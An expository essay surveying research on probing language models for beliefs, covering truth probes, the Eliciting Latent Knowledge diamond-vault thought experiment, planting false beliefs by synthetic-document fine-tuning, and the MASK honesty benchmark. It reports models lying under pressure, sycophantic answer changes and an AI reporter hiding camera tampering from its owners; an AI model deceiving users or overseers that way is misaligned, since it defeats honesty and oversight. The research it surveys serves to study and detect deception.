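Probes usually transfer well between simple statements of fact. Poulis and colleagues found that they transfer much less well when the model has to work something out, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The sentence is true, but checking it requires five facts and a count. Probes for such sentences, and for arithmetic, worked only in later layers. The probe need not be at fault, because someone can know where all five cities are without having counted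 the German ones, and so have no active belief about the total. When Poulis and colleagues told the model to assess whether each sentence was correct, the truth directions changed, and probes could generalise better on factual sentences. The instruction may have led the model to make judgements it would not otherwise have made.

Related research uses probes to predict whether a model's own answer is correct. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that these probes transferred between three sets of factual questions, but that most pairs of probes from different tasks pointed in very different directions and did not transfer. A model's chance of answering correctly is not the same as its belief about a sentence it is given, so this result is less direct evidence against a single representation of truth.

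In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of them worked well on the other four. The same probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to please the user. To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions without context and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated each question with a message from a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a lie.

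The model may not have been lying. A student who changes her answer when a mathematician disagrees has often changed her mind, and the user's claim of expertise is likewise evidence for the model. If the model had come to believe the new answer, a probe that read its beliefs would correctly find no lie. Ying and colleagues did find that a probe trained on these cases could detect them almost perfectly, so the model's activations differ between giving in to the user and keeping its answer. But that difference could appear whether the model was flattering the user or deferring to an expert.

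Role-play causes similar trouble. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 of their responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly at telling correct answers from incorrect ones given in the same character. If a probe classifies the physician of 1650 as sincere about yellow bile, it may have detected the physician's belief or failed to detect the network's. An interpreter has to decide whether the physician or the network is the agent before judging whether the probe has made a mistake.

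### Four standards for a belief representation

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) respond to these failures by proposing four standards. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. The last column of the table adds the closest constraint from the philosophical debate.

| Standard | What it excludes | Why it isn't enough alone | Closest constraint |
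|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: mostly right where the model should be | Features unrelated to truth, such as "Banana" and "Shed" | Common opinion may fit the test sentences equally well | Davidson's correspondence |
| Coherence: consistent across negation, combination and rewording | A feature that ignores "not" | A fictional character's beliefs can be coherent | Davidson's coherence |
| Uniformity: the same code for every subject | One direction for cities and another for sums | Whether a sentence contains "not" can also have one code | Lewis's naturalness |
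| Use: helps to determine what the model writes | Information that the model contains but ignores | The effect of a belief depends on the model's aims | Lewis's fit |

Levinstein and Herrmann had already illustrated why use matters with the example of an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. You can make excellent forecasts by reversing his predictions, but your forecasts are not his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own. A probe may likewise extract accurate information in a form that the model never relies on.

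Researchers test for use by changing a representation while the model is running and observing the effect. This works well for concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one version of Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in its answers on unrelated subjects. Beliefs are harder to test because their effects depend on what the model is trying to do. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, someone who wants to save money asks a model whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. If we change the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" from true to false, a helpful model might recommend the $75 one "because it is cheaper". But a model trying to cheat the buyer might have recommended the $75 one before the change and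 the $50 one after it. Lena's interpreter had the same difficulty, since a different belief about rain, combined with a different desire, could explain the same behaviour.

Uniformity prevents the interpreter from choosing a new direction for each topic, much as Nadia's interpreter had to avoid choosing a new *k* for trains, cafés and hairdressers. However, Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity on practical grounds. We can learn what a model believes about questions we can't answer ourselves only if the code we found elsewhere still applies. They add that what counts as uniform depends on the techniques available, whereas naturalness was supposed to be independent of the interpreter. If uniformity were part of what makes something a belief, a model could acquire beliefs because an engineer had invented a better probe. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this result as long as they are only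 saying when it is useful to talk of belief.

The standards can also conflict. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their data at once worked on every kind of sentence, which suggests a fairly uniform representation. But the model performed slightly worse when they pushed its activations along general directions, and became more confident in correct answers when they pushed along directions specific to one subject. So there was little evidence that this model used the most uniform candidate, and the best evidence of use was for the subject-specific directions. Herrmann and Levinstein give no rule for weighing the standards against each other, just as Lewis gave none for his constraints.

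Under Lewis's requirement of fit, a belief should also change in the right way when the agent receives new evidence. None of the four standards covers this. Herrmann and Levinstein consider what a model believes at a single time and leave changes of belief for later work. Researchers can test for such changes. Poulis and colleagues report earlier findings that putting a premise before a sentence can change a probe's output for that sentence, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) therefore calls truth directions "context sensitive". If the premise is good evidence, this sensitivity is a reason to think that the probe has found a belief.

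### Requiring accuracy without denying error

Choosing a probe by its accuracy seems to conflict with the aim of finding out what a model gets wrong. Suppose an interpreter has 1,000 sentences labelled true or false, and the model believes common myths that contradict 40 of the labels. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would score 96 per cent, while one that read what scientists accept would score 100 per cent. If the interpreter chooses the probe with the higher score, he will conclude that the model doesn't believe any of the myths.

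Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this by requiring accuracy only on some subjects. They compare the interpreter to someone learning a foreign language, who starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, rather than about monetary policy. The interpreter should test the probe only on sentences where he knows the truth and has good reason to expect the model to know it too. Once he has found a suitable representation, he can use it to look for false beliefs on other subjects, as Davidson's interpreter did with Mira's word "nuru".

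The restriction removes the penalty for reading the model's errors, but it doesn't identify the right probe, because both probes score 100 per cent when the interpreter leaves out the 40 myths. To choose between them, the interpreter has to change each representation and see which one affects the model's answers as a belief would.

He also has to know which 40 sentences to leave out, and he can't use the probe to find out because he is still building it. He could ask the model about each sentence in several neutral ways and drop those where its answers differ from his. But he would then be assuming, as Ying and colleagues did, that its neutral answers are sincere. Alternatively, he could ask what someone who had read the training text would reasonably believe. Herrmann and Levinstein consider replacing accuracy with reasonableness, which they note is closer to Lewis's version of charity,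 but decide against it because reasonableness is harder to test. Yet they choose test sentences on which the model "will or should have true beliefs" given its training data. They therefore judge what it is reasonable for the model to believe before anyone measures accuracy.

They also prefer accuracy because true beliefs help to explain why models perform so well. This reason is convincing when a model repairs a program, since false beliefs about the code would usually make it fail. It is less convincing when the task is to predict what people write. To continue a casual article about the Great Wall, a model needs to represent what casual writers say about it, and whether they are right may not matter. Success is then at least as good evidence that the model represents common opinion as that it represents the truth.

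Suppose the interpreter has done all this and applies his probe to the 40 conversations about the Wall. If the probe's output changes with the tone of the conversation, the model may have no settled belief, or the probe may have stopped tracking belief when the tone became casual. He could learn how often probes fail by testing them on models whose beliefs he already knew. Cooney (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that probes were much worse at detecting lies in models trained to hide a belief than in models prompted to lie.

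## Testing attributions where model and interpreter disagree

If an interpreter tests a probe only on sentences that he and the model agree about, he can't tell whether it detects the model's beliefs or only reproduces his own. He needs questions on which they disagree, but he rarely knows in advance which those are. Researchers have therefore created disagreements deliberately. Some train a model to believe a falsehood, and others give a model a reason to say something it doesn't believe.

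### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem by imagining an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of complicated machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system looks for actions whose predicted video people would approve of. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that video accurately, the predictor must somehow represent the fact that someone will tamper with the camera, and the owners would like to find out what it represents.

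To do so, they train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions in English. The training examples come from a weaker AI that runs the vault so simply that people can see exactly what happened. Two different reporters would answer every training question correctly. One, the direct translator, uses the predictor's internal state to work out where the diamond is. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

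| What happens | "Is the diamond there?" (direct translator) | "Is the diamond there?" (human simulator) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in front of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the lens with a photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody could detect | No | Yes |

Training can include only the first three situations, because nobody could supply the right answer for the fourth. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the two reporters have the same loss and that nothing in the method favours the honest one, not that training would produce the human simulator. If people mislabel an example, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it copies their mistake.

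The human simulator resembles an interpreter who maximises agreement, but an interpreter who followed the principle of humanity would make the same mistake. The predictor starts from the same opening video and list of actions that people can see, and its only advantage is that it can infer more from them. An interpreter who asked what he would think given this evidence would conclude that the diamond was safe. He would need to know how the predictor reasons to do better.

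He would also need to translate its concepts. In one of the report's examples, the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which description covers it. This is easy because each description corresponds to a region of space, but other human concepts may not match anything in the predictor so neatly.

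To penalise the human simulator for relying too little on the predictor's internal state, one might reward reporters whose answers change more when that state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses this proposal and gives a counterexample. Suppose a person who saw the video would be 90 per cent sure that the diamond was there. A reporter could use the predictor's internal numbers like a ten-sided die and answer "no" whenever it rolled a 1. Its answers would depend on the predictor's state but reveal nothing about the theft.

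### Alice's sums and Bob's

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied this problem experimentally in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for example, the first digit of Bob's answer is one too high, so 23 + 45 gives 78 instead of 68.

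They trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name, where the model gives the correct answer, so a probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or the model's answer. They then tested the probes on prompts with Bob's name. Probes on the middle layers mostly still tracked the correct answers, even though the model gave Bob's answers. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the difference in score between a probe that tracks Bob's answers and one that tracks the correct answers.

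It recovered 75 per cent when the researchers trained it on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. On average, a probe that followed Bob ranked a true answer above a false one 53 per cent of the time, and one that followed the truth did so 87 per cent of the time. Recovering 75 per cent of that difference therefore means scoring about 79 per cent. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, recovered only 15 per cent when the researchers trained it on prompts of both kinds.

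These results show that a probe can detect more than what the model is about to say. They don't show that it detects the model's opinion rather than the experimenters', because the experimenters know the correct sums and a successful probe agrees with them on every one. Probes trained on Bob's answers also failed to follow the model's output when the researchers applied them to Alice's prompts. The activations may therefore carry both characters' answers, whichever character is in the prompt. If so, the main reason to treat Alice's answers as the model's knowledge is that they are true, and an interpreter who reasons this way is again relying on charity.

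### Planting a false belief

For a harder test, the model has to believe something that the interpreter rejects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of bringing this about:

- Prompting puts the falsehood into the model's standing instructions, in the most convincing form the researchers could find.
- Mechanistic editing changes the particular weights that link one concept with another, such as cakes with an oven temperature.
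- Synthetic document fine-tuning continues the model's training on thousands of invented articles and textbook passages that take the falsehood for granted.

They used 24 falsehoods and usually planted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The least plausible included the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, and the most plausible were invented events set after the model's training data ended. For each falsehood, the third method used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and the same number of ordinary web pages.

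The researchers then tested how widely the cake model applied the falsehood by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. To test how firmly the model held to the falsehood, they told it that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated the falsehood, and had another model argue against the falsehood for four turns.

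Mechanistic editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the falsehood in code and estimates but often abandoned it under pressure. Models trained on documents usually passed both kinds of test, except on the least plausible claims. One such model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a separate experiment with a reasoning model, up to about 1,200 tokens of extra thinking barely changed planted beliefs.

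Probes gave a less clear result. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and counted a success only when the probe classified the planted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. Prompting and document training both did well by this measure, again except on the least plausible claims. But the prompted models were the ones that gave way when challenged. They may have accepted the falsehood only for the conversation, as a barrister accepts her client's innocence, and an interpreter who used only this probe could not have distinguished such acceptance from belief.

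Stricter probes found more differences. The researchers planted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in a smaller model. They then trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, planted or not, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. Among the falsehoods planted with documents, the probes missed all the invented recent events and three of the five claims about earlier events, but detected most of the others.

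To avoid training a new model for every falsehood, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model on documents about thousands of falsehoods, with the relevant falsehood in a marked slot before each document. They hoped the model would then believe any new claim placed in the slot. They define the belief rate as the proportion of answers that act on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about claims the model had not been trained on, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 falsehoods and 0.86 after 10,000. When a user pushed back, these beliefs were weaker than beliefs planted by training on documents about the claim itself.

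They also converted activations in the middle layers into words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false claim from the slot, but not when the trained model did. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't internally rejecting the claim while outwardly accepting it.

### What a planted belief can test

Planted beliefs are the best test of whether an interpreter has taken account of the agent's evidence. The cake model was trained on 40,000 documents that the interpreter knows are invented. If a method reports that the model believes cakes should be baked at 450°F, its report follows the model's evidence, whereas a human simulator's would follow the interpreter's.

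Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and found little difference in how firmly the model believed the falsehoods. Repeating a claim clearly and consistently mattered much more. An interpreter who trusts a university more than an anonymous page, and assumes the model does too, would misjudge how firmly it believed each claim.

In their tests of firmness, however, Slocum and colleagues count holding out for four turns as a sign of deep belief, whether the model has good reason to trust what it read or is simply bad at changing its mind. Someone who believed the 450°F claim and could follow an argument ought to have second thoughts when an opponent pointed out contradictions. Under Lewis's requirement of fit, belief should also respond to evidence.

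These experiments hardly test whether an interpretation captures the agent's own way of conceiving of things, because the researchers write each falsehood in their own terms. The model and its interpreter disagree about the temperature, but both have the concepts of a cake and an oven. In the pond example, Mira distinguished frogs from toads, while her interpreter saw only frogs. An experimenter could build a similar case by writing documents in which imaginary naturalists use two names for animals that everyone else puts in one class, and never explain the difference. A good method should then report that a model trained on these documents recognises two kinds. Slocum and colleagues note that they studied isolated facts, not connected systems of belief or beliefs about values.

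### Answers with and without pressure

The other kind of experiment leaves the model's beliefs alone and tries to change what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains about 1,500 situations that encourage a model to state a falsehood, such as a request to write a press release for an organisation with something to hide. Each situation concerns a proposition whose truth the researchers know. They ask the model about this proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. They count consistent answers as the model's belief, and compare that belief with what the model says under pressure.

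The model lies when its statement under pressure (*S*) differs from its belief (*B*), and is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth (*T*). The table applies these definitions to invented answers about the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 per cent.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4, 11.4, 11.4 | 4 | Accurate belief, lie |
| 9, 9, 9 | 9 | Inaccurate belief, honest statement |
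| 9, 9, 9 | 11.4 | Inaccurate belief, lie |
| 11.4, 9, 14 | 4 | No belief, so no lie |
| 11.4, 11.4, 11.4 | Declines to give a figure | Accurate belief, evasion |

In the third row, the benchmark counts a true statement by the model as a lie. An interpreter who maximised truth would have taken that statement as the model's belief. The comparison therefore allows for the model having beliefs that the interpreter thinks are false, and the model's honesty is measured against its own answers.

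Among ten well-known models, the proportion of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but were not more honest (−0.60). A method that treated every false statement as a false belief would have missed this difference between accuracy and honesty.

Later models did better. A forum post, *Smarter Models Lie Less*, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet, in thinking mode, avoided lying 95 per cent of the time, but criticises the leaderboard for counting everything except a lie as a success. A model could therefore improve its score by becoming more evasive, or by answering the neutral questions so inconsistently that it no longer counted as having beliefs.

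The benchmark is meant to keep the model's evidence fixed, so its designers excluded prompts that claim new research has overturned an accepted fact. They express every proposition in their own concepts, so this method doesn't test how the model conceives of things either. It is more informative about values. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued honesty. Models that valued it more lied less. But the benchmark doesn't measure how much evidence a model thinks a conclusion needs.

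### Lying, acting and changing one's mind

A model's answer under pressure can differ from its neutral answer without being a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a MASK prompt that casts the model as a secret agent who has to tell the US president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was safe, but also described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze. It seems to have been writing a scene, and an author doesn't lie to readers by writing a character who lies.

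In this prompt's category, the instructions supply the relevant facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the benchmark therefore asks no neutral questions in this category. This assumes that the model believes the information in its instructions. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to meet such prompts in real use, and the larger and newer ones found most of the MASK prompts unconvincing. When asked who would write them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher.

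A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen, which contradicts what it says without the prompt, so a simple comparison would count the statement as a lie. But Gemini was very hard to talk out of its new identity. It almost always dropped personas from the MASK prompts when told it could stop role-playing, and it was less persistent when asked to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that Gemini had probably changed its mind. Such a change would be reasonable, since a model has little evidence about its own name apart from its training and its instructions.

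Ren and colleagues have some evidence that their benchmark detects lies. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they removed the pressure and asked it whether what it had said was true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's classification in 83.6 per cent of the cases in which it had clearly lied or been honest. This counts against the suggestion that the pressure usually changed what the model believed. It counts less against the suggestion that the model was role-playing, because an actor would also admit after a performance that her lines were false.

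Even neutral questions may put pressure on the answer. A pupil who thinks her textbook is wrong may still give its answer in an examination, however calmly the examiner asks. Training might likewise lead a model to answer neutral questions with what it expects people to approve of. It would then be doing what the human simulator does, and it could do so consistently enough to pass all five checks. On the myth reading of the Great Wall conversations, the model was doing this with careful questioners. Comparing neutral with pressured answers can't rule out such a reading, because the comparison assumes that the neutral answers are sincere.

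### Whether planted beliefs are like other beliefs

A method that works on planted beliefs might fail on beliefs that a model acquired in the ordinary way. The strict probes give this worry some support, since they distinguished most planted falsehoods from real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe responded partly to features for hypothetical scenarios, which could mean that the model stores planted claims somewhat like suppositions. Document training can also make a model bring up the planted subject where it is barely relevant. Sutradhar and Roger add that a model trained on a single falsehood became worse at distinguishing real entities from invented ones, while their own model, trained on many falsehoods, kept most of this ability.

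But a model may store two claims differently and still believe both. The same probe responded to how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected the style in which the model learned the claim. The planted truths partly control for this, because a probe that reacted only to planting would have rejected them too. When the researchers left the planted truths out of the probes' training, the probes identified more of the claims about earlier events, so some of what they detected in that version was probably a sign of planting rather than disbelief.

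Pretence is a more serious alternative, and the researchers tested for it. They told a model to pretend that a falsehood was true and to answer every question accordingly. It did well on direct questions but much worse when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. Models trained on documents kept their answers when told to examine their reasoning, so they don't seem to have been pretending.

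The method works best on invented recent events, which the original model often already found plausible and had no evidence against. It is least reliable when the model has strong reasons to believe the opposite, which is where an interpreter would most like to use it. An interpreter who tests his probe on the successful cases will learn more about how it handles a falsehood the model had little reason to reject than about how it handles a mistake that has shaped what the model thinks about a whole subject.

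### The experimenter's own criterion

An experimenter who uses a planted belief as a test has to know that the planting worked. Smith and colleagues point out that the only way to find out is to use the same methods as for any other belief. Slocum and colleagues examine how widely the model applies a claim, how firmly it keeps to the claim and how it represents the claim internally. They use another model to classify each answer as fitting the false version of the world or the true one, and they leave out answers that don't clearly fit either. These are reasonable signs of belief, but choosing them is already interpretation. If they are the wrong signs, a probe that agrees with them will be wrong too.

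The danger grows when researchers train a model to satisfy the criterion. After the first stage of training, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for acting on the claim in the slot without mentioning the slot. They define the belief rate as how often the model does this. The rate rose on several tests, but they acknowledge the model may only have learned not to mention its source. They say that by "believes" they mean the model behaves as if it believes.

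An experimenter can learn something even without a perfect criterion by applying a method to the same model before and after the training. His own opinion about cakes is the same both times. If the method reports 350°F before and 450°F after, it can't simply be reporting his opinion, which excludes the human simulator for this question whether or not the model fully believes in 450°F. The method might still be reporting what the documents say rather than what the model believes, and only tests of what the model does with the claim can exclude that.

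A model's behavior is also the best evidence of what it has learned when it doesn't state it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. Another model can try to guess the word from the hints, and researchers can look for it inside the model that gives them. When one model gave hints about "smile", that word became highly probable in layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. The researchers could check this result because they had chosen the word and the hints showed that the model was using it. However, knowing a secret word is much simpler than having a belief about the world, and the model has no mistaken view here for an interpreter to overlook.

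Smith and colleagues think models that act, such as coding agents, will provide better evidence than models that only talk. If a model tells a customer that cakes bake at 350°F and then programs his oven for 450°F, the oven setting is a good reason to doubt what the model said. But an interpreter is often unsure of a language model's aims as well as its beliefs, whereas he can assume that an animal wants to eat and to avoid being eaten.

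Smith and colleagues also doubt that every question about content has an answer. Someone who has left her keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. The cake model might believe that cakes turn out best at 450°F or only that 450°F is the standard advice, and it would write the same oven code either way. An experimenter could ask what temperature it would try if it wanted to improve on the standard advice. If no such question distinguished the two beliefs, Smith and colleagues would accept that there may be no fact about which one the model has.
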